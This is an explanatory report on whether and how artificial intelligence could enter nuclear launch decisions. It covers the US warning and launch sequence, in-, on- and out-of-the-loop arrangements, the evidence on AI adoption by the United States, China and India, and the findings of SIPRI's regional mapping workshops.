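# AI and nuclear launch decisions: international mapping exercises and the debate over human control

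## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where could AI enter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human intelligence, such as recognising objects in photographs or drawing conclusions from reports. Nuclear-armed states already rely on software in the systems that would warn them of an attack and transmit an order to fire. Since about 2019, research institutes and expert groups from several countries have tried to map where newer kinds of AI could enter those systems and how they might affect a decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same period, some governments have promised that humans will continue to make that decision, and researchers disagree about what the promises mean.

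Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. American NC3 has about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects that running and modernising it will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

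Any system for controlling nuclear weapons has two conflicting aims. The weapons must always fire when the rightful authority orders it, even during a surprise attack, and they must never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine nuclear-armed states and finds that each strikes a slightly different balance, which also shifts over time.

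### The launch sequence in the United States

Launch authority is the legal and practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president alone holds it. The Congressional Research Service explains that he may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study that draws on official documents and interviews with former officials, gives the fullest recent account of how a launch decision would unfold. It starts with an apparent missile attack, the case planners built the system for.

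**Detection.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of large rocket engines almost as soon as they ignite. Ground stations process the data and pass it to NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Duty teams initially tell their commanders how confident they are that missiles are on the way. If that confidence is high, the president could hear of it within minutes of the launch.

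**Confirmation.** Five large radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, could detect intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes into their flight. At this stage, a rule called dual phenomenology requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, because a fault or odd reflection that causes a false alarm in an infrared camera should not affect a radar. The rule shapes how warning officers assess a possible attack, but it does not bind the president. Knight-Boyle notes that the president might order a launch before the radars had provided any data.

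The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the warning process into four steps. In surveillance, sensors collect data on events. In correlation, analysts and computers combine the data with intelligence. In warning, staff speak to the sensor sites to check what the displays show. In assessment, a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, that commander is the head of NORAD, and the assessment includes the commander's own opinion of whether the data are valid.

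**Advice.** An emergency conference then links the president with whichever senior advisers the operators can reach. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief him on strike options, and the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would add their views if he wanted them. Once they begin discussing the use of nuclear weapons, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre opens a separate, formal "nuclear decision conference".

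A military aide always stays near the US president, carrying the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a "black book" of prepared strike options. Planners work out these options long in advance from the president's written guidance, and lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict. The president can choose one, ask for a new one, or wait. Strategic Command can plan a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but planning one with hundreds would take longer than a crisis allows.

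**Authentication and transmission.** The president reads a code from a card, the "biscuit", to prove that he is the person entitled to give the order. Contrary to popular belief, the code doesn't unlock anything. The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which identifies the plan and launch time and includes the codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it could take one minute.

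**Execution.** Crews take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with those in the message. Five crews of two officers share each squadron of 50 silo missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys at the set time, and two votes fire the squadron's missiles, so the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. On a submarine, four people must take part. Silo missiles could launch two minutes after the order and submarine missiles after about fifteen, though Lewis's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* puts the submarine figure at twelve. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

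A president could also start the sequence by deciding to strike first. The order would follow the same path, but without incoming missiles there would be no deadline. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that the command centre would then ask questions, call in advisers and refuse an illegal order. That check depends on people having the time and authority to question the order.

### The minutes available, and launch on warning

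A missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Once the time needed for detection, assessment and launch is subtracted, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, according to analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, estimates two or three minutes at best. The time left depends largely on how long officers need to rule out a false alarm, which nobody can know beforehand.

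These limits apply only if a president wants to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. Launch on warning is a posture in which a state may fire after it detects an attack and before the warheads land. (American officials often speak of "launch under attack".) Its rationale is that silos do not move, so an enemy who knows where they are could destroy the missiles inside. Blair (2007) described both the American and Russian systems as geared to this posture, with a decision process so scripted that it amounted to "going to war by checklist".

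Critics and defenders of this posture disagree about how much it drives the decision. US policy also lets a president "ride out" an attack and retaliate with surviving forces, mainly submarines. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on prompt launch. Critics answer that the option of prompt launch itself creates the danger, because the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War and a leader without that option would have to wait for better information. Defenders doubt that any president today would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Congress was concerned enough to order a study of ways to give the president more time, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out.

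The shortage of time is also the main reason for interest in AI in this field. At a February 2025 workshop recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), some participants hoped that faster analysis would give leaders longer to think. Others expected the reverse, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions on both sides. No software can make a radar detect a missile before it rises above the horizon, so AI can save time only in the processing and discussion that follow. A state can also gain time without AI. Lin observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a country that gave up its silo missiles would have no need to launch them on warning.

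### Launch authority in other states

Several nuclear-armed states, like the United States, give one political leader the legal authority to order a launch. In France and Russia it is the president, and in Britain the prime minister. Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases too. India and Pakistan assign the decision to a command body that the prime minister chairs. China has published little about its procedure.

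Lewis and Tertrais stress that the authority to order a launch differs from the ability to carry it out. In almost every nuclear-armed state, that authority is held far above the crews who could physically launch, and states keep the two apart with some form of two-person rule. The rule may require two officers to act together, a second official to verify the order, or separate chains of command for missiles and warheads. Each form adds a person who must act before an order or a mistake can lead to a launch.

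### What nuclear command does every day

The Pentagon divides nuclear command into five standing functions, and AI could serve in any of them. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, has proposed six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: the stakes are low; commercial firms do something similar; a person has time to review the output; someone can check the output against known facts; operators can switch the AI off without losing the rest of the system; and there is a way to contain the worst failures. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) made a rough count of how many of these conditions each function meets.

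| Function | What it covers | A possible use of AI | Conditions met, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Upkeep, staffing and security of weapons in peace and crisis | Forecasting which missile part will fail next | 6 |
| Planning | Writing and updating strike plans | Finding the best flight path for a cruise missile | 5 |
| Situation monitoring | Watching for attack, following world events and the state of one's own forces | Flagging anomalies in early-warning data | about 4 |
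| Force direction | Preparing, sending and authenticating orders | Verifying the identity of a sender and the integrity of a signal | 2 |
| Decision-making | Assessment, consultation and choice by leaders | Comparing response options during a crisis | 1 |

Lin calls this a strawman, and his entry on situation monitoring shows why. He says monitoring leaves enough time for a person to review what the AI produces. That is true on an ordinary day, when an analyst can spend an afternoon on a satellite image. It is much harder to accept for early warning (the satellites, radars and analysis that detect a possible missile attack) in the first ten minutes of a real alarm. The same function carries different risks in these two cases, so a judgement about AI in "monitoring" as a whole is of little use unless it specifies the task and the time allowed for it.

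### Rule-based systems, machine learning and language models

"AI" covers kinds of software that differ in whether they give the same answer each time they receive the same data, and in whether anyone can find out why they gave it. Both differences matter a great deal to a warning officer.

A rule-based system follows rules written by people, such as reporting a missile if the heat signature exceeds a set value and the track bends a certain way. The same input produces the same output, and an engineer can trace how the system reached it. The Soviet Union and the United States used such systems during the Cold War, and according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), early warning still relies on them to identify a launch and calculate its trajectory before human operators validate the result. These systems can handle only what their designers foresaw, and people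 must keep rewriting the rules as circumstances change.

A machine-learning program learns from large amounts of example data instead of following hand-written rules. It adjusts its parameters, a vast set of internal numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. It can then recognise things that nobody knows how to describe in a rule, such as a mobile launcher under camouflage netting. But even an engineer who can see every parameter may be unable to explain, in terms a commander could use, why the program classified an object as a launcher. The results are also only partly repeatable. A model with fixed parameters will normally return the same answer to the same input, but a change too small for a person to notice can flip the answer, and some models' parameters keep changing while they are in use. Such models also tend to fail when conditions differ from those in the training data. This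 is a serious problem for early warning because no one has data from a real nuclear missile attack, and Dumbacher counts the lack of good training data among the chief obstacles.

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems trained on text. They can take on almost any task that someone can describe, including summarising intelligence reports or making a case for and against a strike. Most of them choose each word partly by chance, so the same question can produce a different answer on a second try unless the operator turns that feature off. They can also produce fluent falsehoods. A language model could mislead an officer more than other kinds of AI would when asked to explain an answer, because the explanation is also generated text and need not match the process that produced the answer. The explanation may persuade the officer even if it is unsound,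 and unlike the trace from a rule-based system, it doesn't give an engineer a reliable record to check.

### In, on and out of the loop

People debating military automation use three phrases to describe the human role. With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot act until a person takes a positive step. For example, a Minuteman missile stays in its silo until officers turn their keys.

With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A nuclear version would be a warning computer that starts a countdown when it detects an attack and sends the launch order at zero unless an officer cancels. No state is known to have one. The closest existing systems are in missile defence, where interceptors have to fire within seconds. Lin describes Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air and missile defence system, as highly automated.

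With a **human out of the loop**, nobody can intervene once the system is running. An example would be a device that fires the surviving missiles if it detects nuclear explosions on home soil and receives no signal from the leadership. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly came close to this but left the last step to duty officers.

The phrases describe just one of the many steps in a launch. The same chain of command could have a person in the loop when the keys are turned but none when software sorts the warning data.

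### Launching, recommending and shaping what the leader sees

"AI in nuclear command" can mean three different arrangements, each of which calls for different safeguards. Public debate tends to treat them as one idea, usually a computer that starts a war.

The most dramatic possibility is that AI could make the launch decision. Lin knows of no serious proposal to give a computer that decision, and calls the picture of ChatGPT with the launch codes a caricature. Lin may be slightly overstating the point, since the Federation of American Scientists notes that some analysts, though few, have pushed for delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems.

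AI that recommends is a form of decision support, software that sorts information, makes forecasts or proposes options while a person decides. It might rank the options in the black book and attach a level of confidence to each. Lin imagines an extreme case, a fully automated chain from raw satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human is still in the loop, because nothing happens until the leader agrees. But the leader's only information comes from the system, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

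In the third arrangement, AI shapes what the leader sees but recommends nothing. It selects which alerts reach a duty officer, merges radar and satellite tracks into one picture, summarises intelligence reports or sets the confidence figure on a display. AI is most likely to enter in this way. Dumbacher expects most of the current American modernisation to replace analogue equipment with digital and add little machine learning, except probably in planning, early warning and the integration of intelligence data. She also regards inaccurate information fed into the command system as the key AI risk.

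Shaping can weaken safeguards such as dual phenomenology while leaving them formally in force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the satellites raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and the radars do too, for unrelated reasons. Both will err on the same day about once in a million days. If one program processes both streams and misreads its inputs on one day in ten thousand, a false alarm that appears to come from both sensors will occur about once in ten thousand days. That is a hundred times as often, even though each sensor works as well as before. Designers can avoid this by keeping the two streams separate until a person compares them, but they then lose some of the speed they wanted from the software.

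A president can reject a recommendation he distrusts, but if software has filtered out an alert or raised a confidence figure, he may see nothing to question, and his officers have little time to check the raw data. Lin finds that official commitments to a human "in the loop" plainly cover the decision to launch, but that it is unclear whether they also cover the assessment of early-warning information that the decision would be based on.

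## How far have nuclear-armed states brought AI into nuclear command?

The United States already uses software to sort the data its warning officers see. Most of the software that officials and experts have described is rule-based, while machine learning appears mainly in development projects and plans. China and India disclose far less, and analysts fill many of the gaps by inference.

Claims about nuclear-armed states' adoption of AI differ in how much evidence supports them. A claim is *documented* when a government, a contract record or people with direct knowledge describe software in use or under development. It is *officially planned* when a government has announced an aim without showing a working system. The weakest claims are *inferred*. For instance, an analyst may conclude that a missile probably uses AI because it has to hit moving ships and AI is good at recognising ships.

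### The United States

The best-documented use is in early warning, where rule-based software already helps to identify launches. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop described similar software that combines data from several command centres to warn of an attack in progress. They thought the military was probably exploring machine learning too, but were unsure whether it was considering language models. Participants in a second meeting, recorded in the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), also took it as settled that parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) contain AI. Neither record identifies the programs, so outsiders cannot tell how heavily early-warning officers depend on them.

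Machine learning for early warning is at an earlier stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, which are objects on a display that look like missiles but aren't. The software classifies objects by their speed, shape and altitude. The project is documented, but this is not evidence that the software is in service. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Merging data in this way could weaken dual phenomenology.

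Strategic Command has publicly favoured AI since at least 2024. General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, said that October that AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions, in testimony quoted at length in Saalman's survey for SIPRI, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). Cotton also said that the command needed data scientists and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear architecture, which suggests that the command had not yet adopted much of it.

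Admiral Richard Correll, who took over Strategic Command in December 2025, has continued to push for AI. In an August 2026 speech in Tampa, reported in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI could supply decision-support tools and quick wargames, and flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, but would not replace humans for key decisions. He also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in fielding new technology, because programmes often fail to mature and agencies keep intelligence data to themselves. This is an official plan with no named system or date. The command is also setting up an NC3 Innovation Alliance with companies and universities, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. The alliance is meant to advance command technology in general, so its connection to AI is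 only an inference.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp updated their 2024 assessment of AI and nuclear stability in War on the Rocks in June 2026. They said nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their example of continuing nuclear work was NC3 cybersecurity. The 2026 roundtable listed searching for software vulnerabilities among the lower-risk uses. An engineer can check a reported flaw against the code before changing anything, without a ten-minute deadline. But a security program may need deep access to the system it protects, and the roundtable's record lists what access models should have among the unresolved concerns.

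Modernisation could bring in more AI. Some proposals would build commercial systems into the future command network, which raises the question of whose reliability standards would apply. Saalman reports that the US Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists potential for AI in equipment that includes very-low-frequency radio receivers, terminals for bomber crews and the president's voice-conferencing system. This list is not an official plan, and the equipment may never use AI.

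The evidence is firmer for AI in work on the weapons themselves. The Air Force uses drones to inspect the skin of B-52 bombers, and in 2023 it announced plans to fit the aircraft with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories, which design and maintain American warheads, would use its models. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI being used on the Trident submarine missile, and she does not count the Minuteman's sophisticated navigation system as AI. None of these uses involves the decision to launch, although a badly inspected bomber or a wrongly certified warhead would still be a serious failure.

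### China and India

Chinese official papers explain the purpose of the country's nuclear forces and give little detail on how leaders command them. A November 2025 white paper describes efforts to build up strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but the passage Saalman quotes does not connect these efforts with AI.

Saalman bases her account of China's command structure on a 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre. According to the study, the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, holds nuclear authority, and its orders would probably go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. China also appears to be building a layered network of radars and warning satellites. Saalman reasons that AI would help China's missile force sift the data and pass on analysis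 in time. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how useful AI would be there.

Contract records and press reports document many Chinese military AI projects outside nuclear command. In 2020 the military branch then responsible for space and cyber operations ordered an AI platform to detect cyber threats and a system to analyse geographic data. By early 2024 its researchers had tested an experimental military AI on two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that the armed forces were using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat support. Saalman points out that the same techniques could serve nuclear planning, but the records do not show that they do.

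According to the published record of the 2025 workshop, the predominant view within China is that the country is moving towards "intelligent warfare" under an increasingly centralised command, though there is little public information. Participants were unsure whether President Xi Jinping shared his officers' enthusiasm for AI. He has gathered so much power in his own hands, and he would have to be willing to trust a machine's judgement.

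Indian officials mostly avoid discussing the link between AI and nuclear weapons. A defence ministry report of July 2022 covers military AI from robots to supply chains but does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian officials whom Saalman interviewed in 2018 would not discuss the link. Official statements on military AI deal mainly with border incursions, terrorism and conventional warfare. The clearest documented link to nuclear forces is in manufacturing, where the director of India's missile laboratory said in February 2025 that it was using AI to streamline production of missiles that include the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi.

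Saalman's other entries for the two countries mainly concern weapons and sensors. The selection below shows how much the evidence varies between entries.

| State | System | What AI does or might do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Jilin-1 observation satellite | Picks out small objects in images, with a reported precision of 95% (2022) | Documented in press reports |
| China | Software from the Air Force Early Warning Academy | Predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles (2022) | Documented as research |
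| China | DF-26 missile | Recognises moving ships | Inferred |
| China | H-6N and H-20 bombers | Combines sensor data and helps the crew to decide | Inferred |
| India | Rafale fighter | Processes airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier models | Documented in trade press |
| India | Control system for future warships, including nuclear vessels | Monitors propulsion, power and damage | Inferred |

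Even if every inferred entry is right, none shows AI assessing an attack on China or India, or advising a leader how to respond. The Early Warning Academy's research comes closest. A glide vehicle can manoeuvre in flight, so predicting its path would help officers judge its target.

### Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Saalman's survey leaves out these six states, and the two American workshops dealt mainly with the United States and China. This lack of coverage is not evidence that the other governments have refrained from bringing AI into nuclear command.

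Russia inherited Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet launch system. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast conversation with two former US officials, includes a discussion of why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. This outside opinion about Russia's needs is not evidence of what Russia has built.

Some of the role of AI in British and French nuclear forces can be inferred from equipment they share with other countries. British submarines carry the same type of Trident missile as American ones, so Saalman's finding about the missile probably holds for them too. Britain also hosts one of the five large radars in the American warning network, and new American software for processing its data could affect what the British and American governments learn in a crisis. The Rafale, listed above for India, also carries France's air-launched nuclear missile,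 and Saalman notes that France has upgraded its older Mirage jets with AI for targeting and reconnaissance. These facts don't show how a French president or British prime minister would receive advice.

Recent American reporting mentions Pakistan and North Korea as countries that others monitor with AI. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) reports that Rhombus Power, a US company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions, tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The company also says that it helped to defuse a crisis between Pakistan and India, after it spotted movements at Pakistani bases that might have been misread as preparations for a nuclear strike. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot officially disclose how it would command them.

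### How AI outside nuclear command can affect a launch decision

The Pentagon's preference for non-nuclear uses of AI is less reassuring because nuclear commanders have no separate supply of information. Strategic Command relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to GovCIO Media, and that agency also serves conventional forces. If its analysts use AI to summarise reports or pick out unusual activity, the results can reach nuclear commanders even if NC3 itself contains no AI.

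An AI model could wrongly classify satellite images and intercepted messages as signs that a rival is preparing its missiles. If an infrared satellite detected an ambiguous flash two days later, officers who had read the earlier assessment might give the flash too much weight as evidence of a launch, even though every part of the nuclear warning system had worked as designed.

The US military has already used such tools in conventional war. During the 2026 war against Iran, it used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened targeting time. Agahi connects this with the bombing of a primary school in Minab on February 28, in which over 150 people died, including at least 123 children. She treats it as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. Whatever part software played in that strike,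 a wrong assessment of a rival's nuclear forces could do far greater harm.

Many sensors and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and participants in the 2025 workshop feared that models built for one purpose would end up serving another as officers grew used to them. Cotton presented closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities as a benefit of AI. If he is right that AI makes this integration easier, a rule that covers only systems labelled "nuclear" will miss more and more of the systems that affect nuclear decisions.

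Conventional AI is most directly linked to launch decisions through "left of launch" operations, which are anything a military does to stop a missile before it takes off, including cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The phrase comes from timelines that run from left to right. The New Republic traces its first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, which called for more affordable missile defence. In 2019, a Trump administration review of missile defence made attacks on launchers part of the defensive posture, alongside interceptors and the hardening of likely targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

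AI could help such operations by finding launchers and judging whether their crews are about to fire. The New Republic infers that Rhombus's products have this potential. It reports that one of them made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) proved accurate. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how common the predicted events were. Suppose a program correctly classifies 78% of harmless missile movements and 78% of real launch preparations. If one movement in a thousand is real preparation, the program will raise about 280 false alarms for every true one. A leader who acted on its warnings would nearly always attack missiles that nobody was about to fire.

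The usual safeguards would not help much with a decision to strike left of launch (before an enemy missile is fired), because satellites and radar would have no missile to detect. Dual phenomenology, which checks for an attack with two independent types of sensor, cannot confirm an intention. The leader would have only intelligence to go on, and the Pentagon is concentrating its AI in conventional intelligence.

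Surveillance can also affect the decisions of the country being watched. China and Russia hide some of their missiles by moving them on trucks, and a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, summarised by Saalman, describes both countries' worry that American AI will learn to track them. The report argues that such tracking would be harmful even if it missed some launchers, since it only has to weaken confidence that enough would survive to retaliate. A government that expects to lose its missiles may be tempted to use them early. Rhombus's account of the crisis between India and Pakistan suggests that better surveillance can also have the opposite effect, by showing that a rival is *not* preparing to attack. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the watching country can also destroy what it sees.

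### Pressures to adopt AI, and reasons for delay

The most practical reason to adopt AI is the volume of data. Agahi argues that satellites, radars and other sources collect more than analysts may be able to process in a crisis. Newer weapons add to the problem. Correll lists cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit among the threats, and China tested a glider on such an orbital system in 2021. A warning network built around ballistic missiles, which follow predictable arcs, has less time to calculate where these weapons are going.

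Rivalry is harder to measure, but officials speak of it openly. In Tampa, Correll said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for tasks from sensing to command and control would have a "possibly existential advantage". The Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. Participants in the 2025 workshop observed that the United States and China each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI to their detriment. Neither can inspect the other's command system, so each may prepare for the worst case. Some participants feared that a state might come to believe its adversary had automated its launch decisions.

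Much of the American nuclear command system is currently too old to run AI in operations. But old systems need replacing, and as ordinary computing comes to depend on AI for basic functions, the new systems may include AI that nobody chose for a nuclear purpose. Workshop participants with government experience added that start-ups often have little finished product to sell, and that such products have little chance of entering the system without clear funding from Congress.

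Caution also slows adoption. Several participants said that people who work on NC3 don't want to take risks with it. Some expected older leaders to distrust AI, while others had found leaders more accepting of it than their subordinates. One panellist at the 2026 roundtable defended slowness, arguing that the time taken by diplomatic messages and human discussion can stop a crisis from escalating.

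Testing is another obstacle, because policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules for them, and AI developers don't understand nuclear operations well enough to foresee how a model might behave there. Suppliers can also disagree with their customer, as Anthropic, which makes Claude, did with the Pentagon over safeguards in February 2026. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance for judging a proposed use of AI in NC3, or for comparing it with a change in doctrine that might gain the same time at less risk. Because modernisation was at an early stage, they thought the government could still write limits on AI into the new system's design requirements.

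## What did the first international mapping exercises, including Chatham House's, ask and find?

In 2025, participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no agreed way to judge a proposed use of AI in nuclear command. By then, research institutes had spent about seven years on a first step towards one, which they often call mapping. They list the points at which AI could affect a launch decision, collect the views of people from different countries on the risks, and rank what governments should deal with first.

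For the radar stage of the American launch sequence, for example, the list would include software that merges radar and satellite tracks. An American specialist might value this software because it could give the president an extra minute or two, while a Russian specialist might fear that it makes the United States readier to launch on warning. Someone then has to decide whether it deserves attention before, say, AI that searches satellite images for missile trucks.

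The findings of a mapping exercise depend on what the researchers choose to list. The European Leadership Network (2022), a London-based group of former officials and experts, built its study around decisions instead of equipment. The first decision it analyses is whether to exercise restraint or signal nuclear resolve. A leader may face that choice weeks before any missile launch, for example when deciding whether to send more submarines to sea. An inventory of launch equipment would leave out this choice, although AI-written intelligence summaries could easily affect it. *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (2021) records the network's earlier pilot workshop, which aimed to identify research questions for later study.

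### SIPRI's three regional workshops

SIPRI had only a handful of earlier studies to build on when it began its project "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability". The project ran for two years with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. SIPRI held workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019. It wanted to make AI experts and nuclear specialists aware of each other's concerns, let people from different regions compare views, and find out how AI might change relations between nuclear-armed states in each region. The organisers expected the effects to differ across three regions, namely Europe and North America, East Asia, and South Asia.

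"Strategic stability" has many definitions. The project's first volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), uses it to mean that countries are confident no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent. This definition extends the mapping well beyond the launch sequence. It includes AI that could help a rival find or destroy missiles, even if it is never used in a command centre, so the project also covered drones, long-range precision missiles and missile defence.

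The Stockholm workshop was mainly for experts from France, Germany, Norway, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, but people from China, India, Israel and Pakistan also attended. Participants therefore came from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Over two days they held panel discussions, then split into small groups to analyse the risks and possible remedies. Fourteen experts from Europe, Russia and the United States wrote essays for the resulting volume. SIPRI followed it with a volume on East Asia, edited by Lora Saalman, in October 2019 and one on South Asia, edited by Petr Topychkanov, in 2020. None of the three volumes was devoted to the Middle East, Israel's region.

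Boulanin examined the nuclear system from early warning to weapons delivery and concluded that machine learning and autonomous systems could in theory be used in every part of it. He expected them to improve its performance but not transform it, and argued that they would leave open the question of how much assessment and decision-making a state should hand over to machines.

The chapters on the United States and Russia describe different approaches to that question. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that Americans commonly agree that a human must decide on nuclear use and that machine learning can only support the decision. Topychkanov reported that Russia had decided in 2011 to reactivate the automated retaliation system that the Soviet Union built during the Cold War, and was exploring autonomous weapons that might carry nuclear warheads. Boulanin calls the Soviet system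 fully automated, but in other accounts duty officers had to take the last step. The contrast between the countries is partly due to the chapters' different subjects, since Stoutland wrote about machine learning and Topychkanov about autonomy. Boulanin suggests that they chose differently because the two states think differently. That is possible, but a Russian chapter on machine learning would have been a better test of the idea.

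Several contributors thought the first concern should be AI in conventional war rather than in nuclear command. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI could raise the risk of nuclear use without being part of any nuclear system. AI lets a military fight a conventional war faster, and a nuclear-armed rival that cannot keep up may fear losing its nuclear forces before it can respond, especially if it already doubts that enough of them would survive an attack. It then has a reason to adopt launch on warning, or even to strike first in a crisis. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich reached a similar conclusion and added that autonomous weapons on opposing sides might react to each other and escalate a fight within a split second. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, applied the argument to combat drones, which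 could break through the air defences that some nuclear-armed states rely on to protect their most important sites.

Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argued that a state may take dangerous measures merely because it believes a rival's AI can defeat its nuclear forces. Governments can use satellites to count silos and bombers, but not to judge how good a program is, so a government that overestimates its rival's software has few ways to discover the mistake. Rickli wanted the nuclear powers to tell each other clearly what their AI can do. But like any proposal for openness about software, his relies on statements that are hard to trust, since a state whose AI could find Russian missile trucks would still say that it could not.

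The engineers who contributed explained why a military might misjudge its own AI as well. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency described a paradox of predictability. Operators need to know what a system will do, but an enemy who can also predict it will exploit that knowledge. Machine learning makes prediction harder for operators, because the methods militaries used to test and certify equipment did not work on models whose reasoning nobody could inspect. Hagström also noted that many important military problems are "data-thin", meaning that there are few recorded examples to learn from, and a simulation may not capture the problem well enough to supply more.

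Shahar Avin at the University of Cambridge and S. M. Amadae at the University of Helsinki widened the focus from nuclear systems to the large computer networks that gather and analyse intelligence for nuclear decisions. An attacker could use machine learning to find weaknesses in these networks, or to target influence campaigns at people who work with nuclear weapons. Their chapter also covers staff and suppliers who would not think of themselves as part of a launch decision.

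The contributors broadly agreed that the main danger was militaries adopting AI without understanding its limits. Some feared states would lower their safety standards to keep up with competitors. They also thought AI mostly worsens old risks, so old remedies would help: promises not to use nuclear weapons first, keeping fewer weapons ready to fire, and sharing information. Some proposed newer remedies, including a legally binding agreement to keep human control over launch decisions and a promise not to use AI to interfere with another state's command system. Two United Nations officials, Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, added that AI could help monitor nuclear tests and detect illegal purchases of weapons material.

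Of the old remedies, lowering alert levels has the strongest case. If no missile can be launched for a day, a false alarm does less damage, whether a flock of birds or a neural network caused it. Information sharing is harder to apply to AI because Cold War verification methods were designed for objects that inspectors could count.

Boulanin presents the essays as an impression of a shared Euro-Atlantic view and warns against reading them as national or official positions. Most of the authors developed their essays from talks at the same workshop and took the discussion there into account. The authors' agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than fourteen people reaching the same conclusion separately.

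### What Chatham House has published

Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London, does not appear to have published an account of an exercise that maps AI across a launch decision. Public sources therefore don't show which countries took part in any such exercise, what the organisers asked or how far the work got. The findings of SIPRI and others cannot be credited to Chatham House. Yasmin Afina of Chatham House and Boulanin gave evidence together to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in March 2023, and neither mentioned such an exercise.

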